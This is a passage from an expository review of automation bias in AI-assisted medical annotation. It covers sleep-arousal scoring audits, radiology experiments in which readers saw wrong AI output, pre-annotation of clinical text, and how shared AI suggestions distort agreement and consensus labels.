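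Using ordinary reading as the reference standard creates the opposite problem. One study in Al-Juhani and colleagues' review included only patients in whom ordinary reading had found something, and reported that the software's users detected 83 percent of those findings. Lesions that ordinary reading had missed could not count in the software's favor.

Comparing two independent readings gives a rough estimate of how many lesions both missed. In Miyazono and colleagues' study, readers without the AI found 1,321 (86 percent) of the 1,532 lesions that AI-assisted readers found, plus 18 that AI-assisted readers missed. If those 18 were also 86 percent of the lesions that AI-assisted readers missed, the total missed was about 21, and the count omits about three lesions that neither group found.

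Three is probably too low, because a lesion behind bubbles is hard for anyone to see. If readers without the AI found only a third of the lesions that their colleagues missed, there were 54 such lesions and 36 are missing from the count. AI-assisted recall would then be about 97 percent instead of 98.8 percent. This problem therefore has a fairly small effect on the result, but only because someone read every video without the AI.

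### Auditing the unflagged time

A laboratory can estimate the AI's misses without reading everything twice. It can divide the unflagged time into short windows and have someone read a random sample of them. If a share p of the windows contain an event, the chance that n random windows are all empty is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

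(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n unflagged windows contains no events, one can say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 3/n of all unflagged windows contain one.

To apply it to recording 14, suppose the night lasted seven hours, or 840 windows of 30 seconds, and each AI suggestion fell in its own window. That leaves 747 windows unflagged. The reader has confirmed 58 arousals. The table shows what we could conclude if an audit of unflagged windows found no arousals.

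| Windows audited, all empty | Share with an arousal, at most | Missed arousals, at most | Recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 75 | 44% |
| 60 | 5% | 37 | 61% |
| 150 | 2% | 15 | 80% |
| 300 | 1% | 7 | 89% |

The AI missed 36 arousals on this night. Checking sixty empty windows, or half an hour of recording, would not be enough to rule out that many misses. Three hundred would be enough, but that is two and a half hours of a seven-hour night, so the laboratory might as well read the whole recording.

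The rule also assumes that the auditor sees every event. If the auditor finds only two-thirds of them, the bound rises to 4.5/n, so finding no arousals in 60 windows would be consistent with up to 56 missed arousals instead of 37. Auditors should not know which windows the AI left blank, since they may look less carefully if they expect to find nothing. Mixing in some flagged windows and hiding the AI's marks would help conceal this.

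Spreading the audit over many patients takes less reading time. Under the same assumptions, the detector left about 7,800 windows unflagged over Kraft and colleagues' 14 nights, and 451 of them contained a missed arousal. A random sample of 300 windows, about 11 minutes of recording per night, would include about 17 of these. From 17 in 300, the laboratory could estimate that between 3 and 9 percent of the unflagged windows contained an arousal. If the reader had accepted all the correct suggestions, the estimated recall would be between about 76 and 91 percent, a range that includes the true figure of 83 percent.

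Such an audit shows whether the detector misses too many events overall, but it can't identify which patients it fails on. Recordings 8 and 14 would contribute about 21 windows each, far too few to tell them apart reliably.

Audits work worst for rare events. Suppose a reader confirms five seizures in a 24-hour EEG by checking only the AI's suggestions, and an auditor then finds nothing in 300 random 30-second windows. By the rule of three, up to about 29 windows in the recording could still contain a missed seizure, so the AI's recall could be as low as 15 percent. To lower that limit to one missed seizure, the auditor would have to read almost the whole recording.

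Auditors are more likely to find missed events if they concentrate on windows where the AI's confidence was just below the threshold. If they check half of those windows and one in 20 of the others, each event they find in the first group counts as two when estimating the total, and each event in the second counts as 20. This makes the estimate more precise when most missed events are just below the threshold, but it does little to help auditors find a seizure to which the AI gave a confidence close to zero.

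## What medical readers do when the AI is wrong

Several research teams have shown clinicians incorrect AI output to test how often they catch the errors. Most of these experiments used single images, such as X-rays and mammograms, instead of long recordings, so their results only partly carry over to event annotation.

### False alarms on chest X-rays

Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The radiologists did the first reading without AI. In the other three, they saw a verdict of "normal" or "abnormal" from what they believed were different AI systems. The researchers had chosen the verdicts themselves and used the same ones each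 time. They made 12 of them wrong, labelling eight healthy patients "abnormal" and four patients with cancer "normal".

Two of the three assisted readings differed only in whether the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's verdict would stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In the last session, they said it would stay, and a box also marked the suspicious area. One radiologist realized the cover story was false, so the results come from the other five.

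| Errors when the AI was wrong | No AI | AI, verdict kept | AI, verdict deleted | AI, verdict kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives (8 healthy patients) | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| Misses (4 patients with cancer) | 2.7% | 33.0% | 26.7% | 20.7% |

All of these increases over unaided reading were statistically significant except the rise in false positives with the box (p = 0.052). The percentages are estimates from a statistical model, based on only 40 readings of healthy patients and 20 of patients with cancer in each condition. Practice can't explain the extra errors, since seeing the images again should have made the radiologists more accurate. It might explain some of the apparent benefit of the box, because that session always came last.

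Without AI, the radiologists already wanted a CT scan for about half of the eight healthy patients, so the AI's false alarms were on images that already looked doubtful. Of the decisions that would have been right without AI, the false alarms turned a net 60 to 71 percent wrong. The eight sleep scorers in Kraft and colleagues' experiment were harder to persuade and accepted an estimated 25 to 37 percent of the wrong suggestions that were new to them.

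The difference may come from the task. Recommending a scan is cautious and doesn't commit the radiologist to a diagnosis. A verdict on a whole X-ray is also hard to refute because the radiologist doesn't know what triggered it. A suggested arousal has a specific location in the recording, so the scorer can check the EEG there. The condition with the box is therefore the closest to event annotation, though false positives were still common in it.

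### False alarms on brain scans

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists using mistakes made by a real AI in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. Each read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with commercial AI software and once without. Both sessions included assisted and unaided readings, so practice should have affected both kinds of reading about equally. In ten of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless structure, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm.

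The radiologists rated each stretch of artery from 1 (an aneurysm is certainly absent) to 4 (certainly present). Three residents, each with a year or less of experience in neuroradiology, rated the places the AI had wrongly marked as aneurysms. Working alone, they gave a 1 in 19 of 30 ratings (63.3 percent), but with the AI they did so in seven (23.3 percent). They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 out of 30 times with the AI, up from nine without it. Three board-certified radiologists gave 18 ratings of 1 alone and 14 with the AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Three senior neuroradiologists gave 19 both times.

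The residents also benefited from the AI, finding 69 percent of the aneurysms alone and all of them with its help. Their specificity fell from 0.81 to 0.66, but with so few readings the drop wasn't statistically significant. The sleep scorers showed the same trade-off.

Of the imaging experiments, Kim and colleagues' is probably the closest to event annotation, because readers had to search a scan and the AI marked locations on it. But Kim and colleagues showed readers five examples in which the marks were correct, then told them to look at the marks first. Readers might have been more sceptical if they had less reason to trust the software, or if they had searched the scan before seeing the marks.

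### A drop measured against correct advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) report a much larger effect. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a grade for every mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

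| Radiologists | Graded correctly, with a correct suggestion | Graded correctly, with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced radiologists graded 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The study did not measure their accuracy without suggestions, so the 60-point gap does not show how much the wrong suggestions lowered it. If they would have graded half of the mammograms correctly without help, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. The harm was smaller still if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder than the others.

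The experiment gives good evidence that the suggestions strongly influenced radiologists. It can't show how much worse they did than they would have without AI, which a laboratory would need to know when deciding whether to use the AI.

### Readers who rejected more false alarms

One mammography experiment that did have an unaided baseline found the opposite effect, with readers raising fewer false alarms when they saw the AI's incorrect marks. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers read 60 mammograms alone and then again at least six weeks later with commercial AI. Of the 14 healthy women in whom the AI had wrongly marked something as suspicious, readers correctly cleared a median of 21 percent alone and 39 percent with the AI.

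Low AI scores may have reassured readers about areas that had worried them, even though the software counted those areas as findings. The AI gave each marked region a suspicion score out of 100 and displayed any that reached 10. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whose mammogram had three marks, two scored 35 and one scored 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when they worked alone, and only two did so with the AI.

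Readers may also be more critical of a machine than of a colleague. Many screening programmes have two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed an AI with those who followed a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Overall, final decisions were still less accurate with the AI as first reader (80.8 percent) than with a person (85.0 percent), because the AI raised more false alarms. Sleep technologists in the experiment by Holm and colleagues treated human and AI suggestions alike, so this scepticism may depend on the profession or what readers know about the system.

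### Cancers without a mark

The sleep-arousal experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the AI fails to flag an event, because its detector missed so few of the consensus arousals. Most of the evidence on omission errors comes from radiology.

In Bernstein and colleagues' study, radiologists working alone missed almost none of the four cancers that the AI would later label "normal". When they were shown that label, they missed between a fifth and a third. The label appeared on the X-ray, and the experimenter read it aloud. But a sleep scorer who reaches a page without suggestions gets no such statement, and may feel freer to disagree with the AI.

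Older software for mammograms worked more like an event detector, since it marked suspicious areas and left the rest unmarked. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave such software to 20 professional readers. They used 60 sets of mammograms, half of them with cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The readers identified only 52 percent of the 30 cancers. To check whether the software had contributed to this result or the cancers were just hard to see, the researchers showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without it. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the software had missed.

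Bernstein and colleagues report that readers found 21 percent of the cancers the software missed when they used it and 46 percent when they did not. These figures can't cover all 20 missed cancers. If readers using the software had found 21 percent of the 20 and all of the other ten, their overall rate would have been 47 percent, not 52. The figures probably cover only mammograms with no marks and leave out those on which the software marked the wrong place.

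The researchers couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. But weaker readers are an unlikely explanation for the gap, since the group with the software had 12 radiologists and the group without it had six. The readers' history with the software is more relevant, because all 20 had used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed about 30 percent of cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and the researchers tried to keep readers from noticing the change. A sleep scorer faces a similar problem when a detector that did well on one patient misses a third of the next patient's arousals.

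The software's users had also been told to examine the films as usual before looking at its marks. Some of them either did not do this or abandoned their first impression when they saw that the software had marked nothing.

Taib and colleagues had the same ten readers read mammograms alone and then with AI, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. On 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the AI. However, no group read the mammograms a second time without AI, so readers may simply have become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round. That would have led them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and both happened. The AI may well have caused such a shift, but then the 32-point fall wouldn't be a response to the missing AI marks alone, and the shift might also have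 affected how readers judged some of the cancers that the AI did mark.

### Searching less or judging more strictly

Readers could overlook an unmarked event because they never looked at it, or because they looked and decided it was nothing. Psychologists have studied the first possibility with simple search tasks. Kunar describes an experiment in which Drew and colleagues asked people to find a letter T among Ls while computer marks pointed to likely places. In other experiments, Kunar and colleagues trained people without medical experience to look for masses in mammograms. Correct marks helped them, but misses rose sharply when a mass was unmarked or the mark was in the wrong place. Drew and colleagues also found that wrong marks harmed performance more when targets were rare, and their eye-movement recordings gave further evidence of over-reliance.

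People can search less thoroughly when they merely expect help. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that computer marks would appear later covered less of the image in their first look than people who had no computer. With second-pass assistance, the "unaided" marks may therefore come from a less careful search than the annotator would make without expecting AI help.

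People also have trouble knowing when they have searched enough. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) point out in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* that searchers don't clearly remember where they have looked and can rarely check every item. If some items are marked, they may stop after checking those. This problem should be smaller in a sleep recording, because the scorer moves through the pages in order and knows which ones are still unread. Skipping pages there is more deliberate, as it was for the scorer who jumped from one suggestion to the next.

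Eye-tracking studies differ on whether marks on an image narrow a radiologist's search. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports a study by Gommers and colleagues in which radiologists with AI looked longer at the marked areas and less at the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. A narrower search does no harm when the marks are right. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* found that readers given boxes on chest X-rays located the lesion sooner but took longer overall and covered more of the lungs.

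In Taib and colleagues' experiment, the change in eye movements was tiny. On cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Over 25 seconds, the median time for a mammogram without marks, the difference is less than one fixation. Fixations were 0.02 seconds shorter with AI, but the sources disagree on where. The conference abstract reports this difference for false alarms, while AuntMinnie reports it for missed cancers.

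These changes seem too small to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. The readers may have looked at many of the cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them, as the contingent criterion model predicts. If so, getting annotators to open every page would solve only part of the problem.

### Does experience protect?

Several experiments suggest that experience helps medical readers resist wrong AI suggestions. In Kim and colleagues' study, false alarms influenced the residents but not the senior neuroradiologists. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, and were less inclined to follow a suggestion that was too high. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI assisted mammography interpretation* reports that six breast radiologists showed automation bias in 36.1 percent of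 cases where researchers had deliberately made the AI wrong, and that the least experienced were the most susceptible.

Doctors outside radiology show a similar pattern. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, medical students deferred to incorrect diagnostic advice from an AI more than experienced primary care physicians did. Xu, one of the researchers, thinks experts can check the AI's explanation against what they already know, while beginners may treat the explanation as part of the evidence.

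Other results are less encouraging. A pilot study of mammography, *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, found that radiologists' errors did not differ significantly with their experience of mammography or of using AI. Taib and colleagues' readers had a median of 14 years' experience, but when using the AI they still missed most of the cancers it had missed. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

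Experience may protect readers better against the AI's false alarms than against its misses. If the AI mistakenly draws a box around a loop in a vessel, a neuroradiologist can recognize the loop, but if it marks nothing, the neuroradiologist has to notice the lesion without a prompt. This would explain why protection is clearest in Kim and colleagues' study, which tested only false alarms, and why Taib and colleagues' experienced readers did so badly on cancers the AI had not marked. The explanation is a guess, because no experiment reviewed here compared beginners and experts on both kinds of error with an unaided baseline. Kim and colleagues also had only three readers at each experience level.

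In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, with feedback from an AI that was right on 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback made both groups more accurate when the AI was right but did not help them when it was wrong. It also did not help students on images that contained an abnormality. Beginners may therefore follow an AI's mistakes without getting the full benefit of its correct answers.

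The scorers in the arousal experiment were all experienced and still accepted many wrong suggestions, so there is little reason to assume that experience alone protects sleep scorers from automation bias.

### Physicians who saw the outcomes

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether physicians learn to distrust a bad AI once they see the results of its mistakes. In two online experiments, 223 physicians each treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half low in sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well or equally badly in both groups.

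| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Patients who got the drug: "high" / "low" label | 89% / 56% | 78% / 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, 0 to 100: "high" / "low" label | 69.5 / 51.0 | 67.6 / 47.2 |
| Correct effectiveness | 50 for both | 0 for both |

The physicians gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label, and after 60 outcomes they still believed it worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed a useless drug had a substantial effect.

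The physicians' own treatment decisions helped hide the error. In the first experiment, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 patients labeled "high" and 17 of the 30 labeled "low". Because the drug worked, about 19 patients in the "high" group recovered, compared with about 14 in the "low" group. The labels therefore seemed right, although the difference came from the treatment. The average physician also had only three untreated patients in the "high" group to compare with the treated ones. The average rating of 69.5 is close to the 70 percent of treated patients who recovered, so many physicians may have reported that figure without considering how many would have recovered without treatment.

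This excuse was weaker in the second experiment. About 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group whatever the physicians did. The physicians also left enough patients untreated, especially in the "low" group, to see that the drug made no difference.

The physicians had some reason to defer to the label. They had no other information about the patients, did not know the disease, and had not been told that the AI was experimental. No comparison group received labels from a human expert, so the physicians may have been trusting labels in general rather than AI in particular. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the system could be a reasonable response to such uncertainty, but argue that the physicians' final judgments should still have reflected the recoveries they saw. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI was more reliable did not follow its labels significantly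 more than others did.

Sleep scorers are in a worse position to learn because they never find out whether they were right to accept or reject an arousal. Reviewing only highlighted events has the same flaw as the physicians' treatment decisions, because readers collect evidence mainly from the events the AI highlights.

### Errors in the laboratory and in the clinic

The main objection to these experiments is that their AI was wrong too often. It erred on 12 of 90 X-rays in Bernstein et al., half of the scans in Kim et al. and 28 of 60 mammograms in Taib et al. If a deployed AI is usually right, a reader who relies on it may do better overall, even if they do badly on the few cases it gets wrong. Readers in these experiments also knew that their mistakes would not harm patients.

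Evidence from practice supports this objection. Sánchez reviews the MASAI trial, which assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two people. Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The rate of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it. If readers had overlooked many visible cancers because the AI did not flag them, the interval cancer rate should have been higher with AI, but it was not. However, the trial measured only the net effect, so AI support may still have caused some omission errors that its benefits outweighed.

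Readers may also change their minds less often when the AI is real. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents using commercial software changed their grade in only 9.7 percent of 2,230 readings. They identified 82.3 percent of the breasts that two experts judged suspicious, up from 72.0 percent. The residents could see their earlier grades, which probably made them more reluctant to change them.

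Readers may be less likely to catch the AI's errors when those errors are rare. Taib and colleagues' readers had plenty of reason to doubt an unmarked mammogram: 14 of the 20 contained cancer, if none of the 14 cancers the AI missed had a mark elsewhere on the image. In a screening programme with eight cancers per 1,000 women and an AI that finds 90 percent of them, fewer than one unmarked mammogram in 1,000 would contain cancer. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search, warned in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that the known rise in misses for rare targets matters when AI sorts screening images. In the experiment by Rainey and colleagues, participants' trust had fallen by the end, after only three examinations with a poor AI, but readers whose AI is almost always right get no such warning.

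A better AI can reduce the total number of missed events even if readers catch a smaller share of its misses. Suppose one AI misses 20 percent of events and readers catch 60 percent of those, which leaves 8 percent undetected. A better AI misses 5 percent, and readers who have come to trust it catch only 20 percent of those, which leaves 4 percent. The total would be lower even if readers caught none of the better AI's misses. But the readers now catch very few events that the AI misses, and a laboratory that counts on them to do so would overestimate its protection.

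False alarms can make up a larger share of an AI's alerts in deployment than in a laboratory study. In Bernstein and colleagues' study, only 8 of the 49 "abnormal" verdicts were wrong. Kim and colleagues cite a sensitivity of 91.2 percent and a specificity of 83.5 percent for aneurysm software. If 2 percent of patients have an aneurysm, only about one in ten flagged scans would contain one. Readers who see that many false alarms will probably learn to dismiss them, along with some correct alerts.

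The lack of real consequences could bias the experiments' results in either direction. Readers might be careless when no patient is at risk. But Kim and colleagues suspect their readers were more thorough than usual, because they had explicit instructions to look for aneurysms. Fear of liability may also make false alarms harder to reject in a hospital. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said they would feel obliged to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it, and Bernstein and colleagues' radiologists made more false positives when they believed the AI's result would be kept on file.

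The objection is weaker for sleep arousals than for cancer screening, because arousals are common and a detector like Kraft and colleagues' makes frequent errors. Scorers would encounter mistakes in every patient's recording, so they would have a better chance of staying alert than someone looking for a single seizure in a day of EEG.

Long-term use of AI might also weaken the skill readers need when it fails. Sánchez cites a before-and-after study of colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of these examinations before their clinics adopted AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. Other changes over the same period could explain the fall. If AI did cause it, short experiments will underestimate how many events long-term users miss when the AI doesn't mark them.

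## Pre-filled labels and the datasets made from them

Clinicians also label recordings and documents to build datasets, which developers use to train and test AI models. A wrong label may not affect any patient directly, but a model can learn the error and repeat it in thousands of later recordings.

To save time, many projects use pre-annotation, in which a model fills in labels before a human annotator begins. Most research on pre-annotation concerns text, and some of the best experiments aren't medical.

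### From finding to correcting

An annotator who starts with an unmarked document has to find each item, decide where it begins and ends, and label it. With pre-annotation, a model has already made many of the marks, and the annotator mainly checks them. The annotator should still look for anything the model missed, but nothing on the screen prompts this search.

People who correct a model's labels overlook fewer easy items than people who label from scratch, but they let some of the model's mistakes through. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Fort and Sagot in which errors were more systematic with pre-annotation and more random without it.

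### Clinicians who marked less on their own

Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*, studied this in 18 clinicians, all recent medical graduates or third- or fourth-year medical students. The clinicians marked medical terms in hospital notes and linked each term to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. As in event annotation, they had to find each term before labeling it.

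In the first part of the study, the clinicians found the terms themselves, and the software only listed ten possible labels for each term they highlighted. With the standard lists, they searched for another label 17 percent of the time when the list contained the right one, and 85 percent of the time when the software had failed to find it. When the researchers had removed a correct label that the software would normally have listed, the clinicians searched only 73 percent of the time. They correctly marked and labelled 53 percent of these terms, compared with 76 percent for clinicians in the other groups. They had apparently learned which terms the software usually found the right label for, and were less suspicious when the label for one of those was missing.

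In the second part, the software marked terms in advance wherever the text exactly matched the vocabulary. These marks covered 76 percent of the 449 terms in the reference standard, and 15 percent of the labels were wrong. One group also saw marks on text that should have had none, such as the word "sister". The researchers took these false marks from errors made by existing software.

| Share of terms that clinicians marked | Without pre-annotations | With pre-annotations |
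|---|---|---|
| Terms the software had marked and labelled correctly | 89% | over 99% |
| Terms the software had left unmarked | 74% | 58% |
| Compound terms the software had left unmarked | 64% | 31% |

The median clinician accepted 17 percent of the wrong labels without changing them, but one accepted 8 percent and another 58 percent. Clinicians who saw the misplaced marks kept a third of them on average. Some of the marks they kept were plainly wrong, such as one that ran across two sentences. No clinician in the other groups marked any of the examples that Levy and colleagues describe, so the suggestions almost certainly caused these errors.

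Only three clinicians worked without pre-annotations in the second part, so the comparison between groups is weak. The change in each clinician's own results between the two parts is stronger evidence. Clinicians who received pre-annotations marked an average of 12 percent fewer terms of the kind the software leaves unmarked than they had in the first part, while those without them marked 4 percent more. Only one clinician improved after receiving pre-annotations.

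Some of the misses may be differences of opinion. The reference standard came from *Robust Benchmarking for Machine Learning of Clinical Entity Extraction* (Agrawal, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020). When the researchers tested their annotation rules on two annotators, they found an overlap of 0.73 between the terms the two marked (1 would mean identical sets). But such differences should affect clinicians with and without pre-annotations alike.

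The clinicians did not notice that they were marking less. In the exit survey, all of them said the pre-annotations had made it easier to mark the remaining terms. One wrote that they double-checked for parts without annotations, but the share of unannotated terms they marked had fallen from 63 percent to 37 percent. Clinicians who had done well in the first part were no less susceptible to wrong suggestions or to this drop.

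We can roughly estimate the overall effect by applying the percentages in the table to all 449 terms.

| Estimated misses | Without pre-annotations | With pre-annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Among 341 terms the software had marked | 38 | 3 |
| Among 108 terms it had left unmarked | 28 | 45 |
| Total | 66 | 48 |

Pre-annotation reduces total misses by about a quarter, but about 94 percent of the remaining misses are terms that the software also missed. When clinicians work without pre-annotation, that share is 42 percent.

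### Why earlier studies found little bias

Earlier studies of clinical text were more reassuring. Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, tested pre-annotation on clinical trial announcements. It saved time, and they found no significant difference in the annotators' performance or agreement with each other. *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* describes two annotators who marked personal details in 2,100 pathology reports. Pre-annotation made them faster with little difference in quality, although the paper warns that a different tool might have lowered quality.

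These findings are compatible with those of Levy and colleagues. By the estimate above, with pre-annotations their clinicians marked about 89 percent of all terms, compared with 85 percent without them. A study that reported only this total would have found no harm, because the gain on easy terms outweighs the loss on the rest. Levy and colleagues note that earlier studies generally had two to four annotators and measured overall agreement rather than how people responded to wrong suggestions. With so few annotators, a test can easily miss a moderate effect.

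The kind of item may also matter. Names, dates and addresses are familiar, so an annotator can probably spot an unmarked one more easily than an unmarked compound medical term.

Earlier projects had mixed results with pre-annotation. The *SemClinBr* team, which built a collection of annotated clinical notes in Portuguese, examined its annotators' errors and found that the software assistant had helped spread inconsistencies through the collection.

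### Checking figures from company reports

The experiment by Beck and colleagues was much larger, though not medical. They showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a greenhouse gas figure that the researchers had chosen themselves but presented as extracted by an AI. The workers had to decide whether each figure was correct.

The researchers randomly varied three conditions. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some workers had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it. The researchers told half the workers that the most accurate tenth would earn a bonus. The results come from the last seven tables, in which four figures were wrong and three were correct.

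Workers judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82 percent of typing errors and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of figures that broke the definitions they had been given, even though these definitions also appeared at the bottom of the screen. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21 percent of workers accepted it.

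Beck and colleagues use "undercorrection" for accepting a wrong AI figure and "overcorrection" for rejecting a correct one. If each error appeared once in the last seven tables, these results imply that both rates were about a third. Most of the overcorrections would have come from the single table with the technical distinction. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it can't show how many of these mistakes the AI figures caused.

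Workers who had to enter a replacement figure rejected fewer figures. They accepted more wrong ones, the result emphasized in the paper's abstract, but also more correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68 percent compared with 66, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for the workers' characteristics. The extra work therefore made people more reluctant to reject a suggestion. The bonus and the accuracy of the first three figures made no clear difference.

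About 1,200 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI at least a week earlier. Those who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. This pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent, but sceptics may differ from other workers in ways the researchers did not measure.

Sceptics also had an advantage in the experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong. If nearly all had been correct, rejecting too many would have been worse than accepting too many. A detector with a low decision threshold comes closer to the experiment's conditions because it makes more wrong suggestions. If the same pattern holds for sleep scorers, the eight in the arousal experiment may have accepted more wrong suggestions than their colleagues would have, because many experts who were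 wary of AI declined to take part.

### Marking events in surveillance video

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, studied a non-medical task closer to event annotation. Eighteen university volunteers marked where events began and ended in surveillance-style videos, named each event and judged whether it was normal. Each volunteer annotated five videos with a model's suggestions and five others without. This gave 180 sessions on 30 videos, with six people annotating each video.

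Suggestions reduced the average time per video by 23 percent, from 190 to 146 seconds, and 13 of the 18 volunteers were faster with them. Annotators also agreed more with each other. Gutiérrez and colleagues measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 when two ways of dividing up a video match no better than chance and 1 when they match exactly. The average score between pairs of annotators was 0.62 without suggestions and 0.67 with them.

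Most of the extra agreement seems to be about timing. With suggestions, start times for the same event varied 27 percent less and end times 42 percent less. The variety of event names hardly changed, and annotators differed more in how many separate events they marked.

The volunteers left only 24 percent of suggestions unchanged. They moved the boundaries of 65 percent and changed the label of half, but deleted none. Gutiérrez and colleagues acknowledge that even annotators who edit heavily may be working within the model's division of the video.

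The study found no measurable shift away from the human consensus. Annotations scored an average of 0.64 against it with suggestions and 0.63 without. But the consensus for each video combined all six annotations, and on average three of those came from people who had seen the suggestions. If the suggestions shifted those three annotations in some direction, they also shifted the consensus that way. Comparing against a consensus of only unassisted annotations would have been a better test.

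### Agreement with each other or with the model

Higher agreement can mean that annotators have converged on the correct labels or on the model's suggestions. Suppose a movement artifact looks like an arousal, and each of two scorers working alone has a 10 percent chance of marking it as one. They will agree 82 percent of the time, almost always by correctly leaving it blank. Now suppose an AI suggests an arousal there and each scorer has a 90 percent chance of accepting it. They will again agree 82 percent of the time, but almost always by wrongly marking an arousal.

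An agreement score can't distinguish these cases. In the sleep experiment, the scorers' labels also became more alike, but this was an improvement by only one of the two reference standards.

When scorers converge on a model's suggestions, their agreement can also hide real uncertainty. The ten scorers in the study by Pitkänen and colleagues often disagreed about arousals. If they had all started from the same model's suggestions, their labels might have agreed much more, and users of the dataset could not have seen which arousals were doubtful.

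### Three annotators and one wrong suggestion

Many datasets have several annotators for each item, and developers combine their labels by majority vote or with a statistical method. The best-known statistical method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, estimates the true labels and each annotator's error rates together, much like the consensus procedure in the sleep experiment. The method assumes that annotators make their errors independently, which is not true if they have all seen the same suggestions.

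Suppose three scorers judge possible arousals, one in five of which is real, so the prior odds are 0.25. Each scorer marks 80 percent of the real arousals and 10 percent of the false ones. A mark therefore multiplies the odds that an arousal is real by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and no mark multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

| Scorers who mark the place | Odds of a real arousal | Probability |
|---|---|---|
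| One of three | 0.1 | 9% |
| Two of three | 3.6 | 78% |
| All three | 128 | 99% |

An AI then wrongly suggests an arousal, and all three scorers accept it without checking the EEG. The method gives a 99 percent probability that the arousal is real, but the three marks contain only one piece of evidence, the AI's suggestion. If the AI is as accurate as one scorer, the correct odds are 0.25 × 8 = 2, a probability of 67 percent, so a third of the arousals accepted this way would be false.

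If one of the three scorers checks the EEG and rejects the suggestion, the method still calculates a 78 percent probability that the arousal is real. It also treats that scorer's blank as a probable miss and lowers its estimate of the scorer's sensitivity, so the scorer's later objections count for less.

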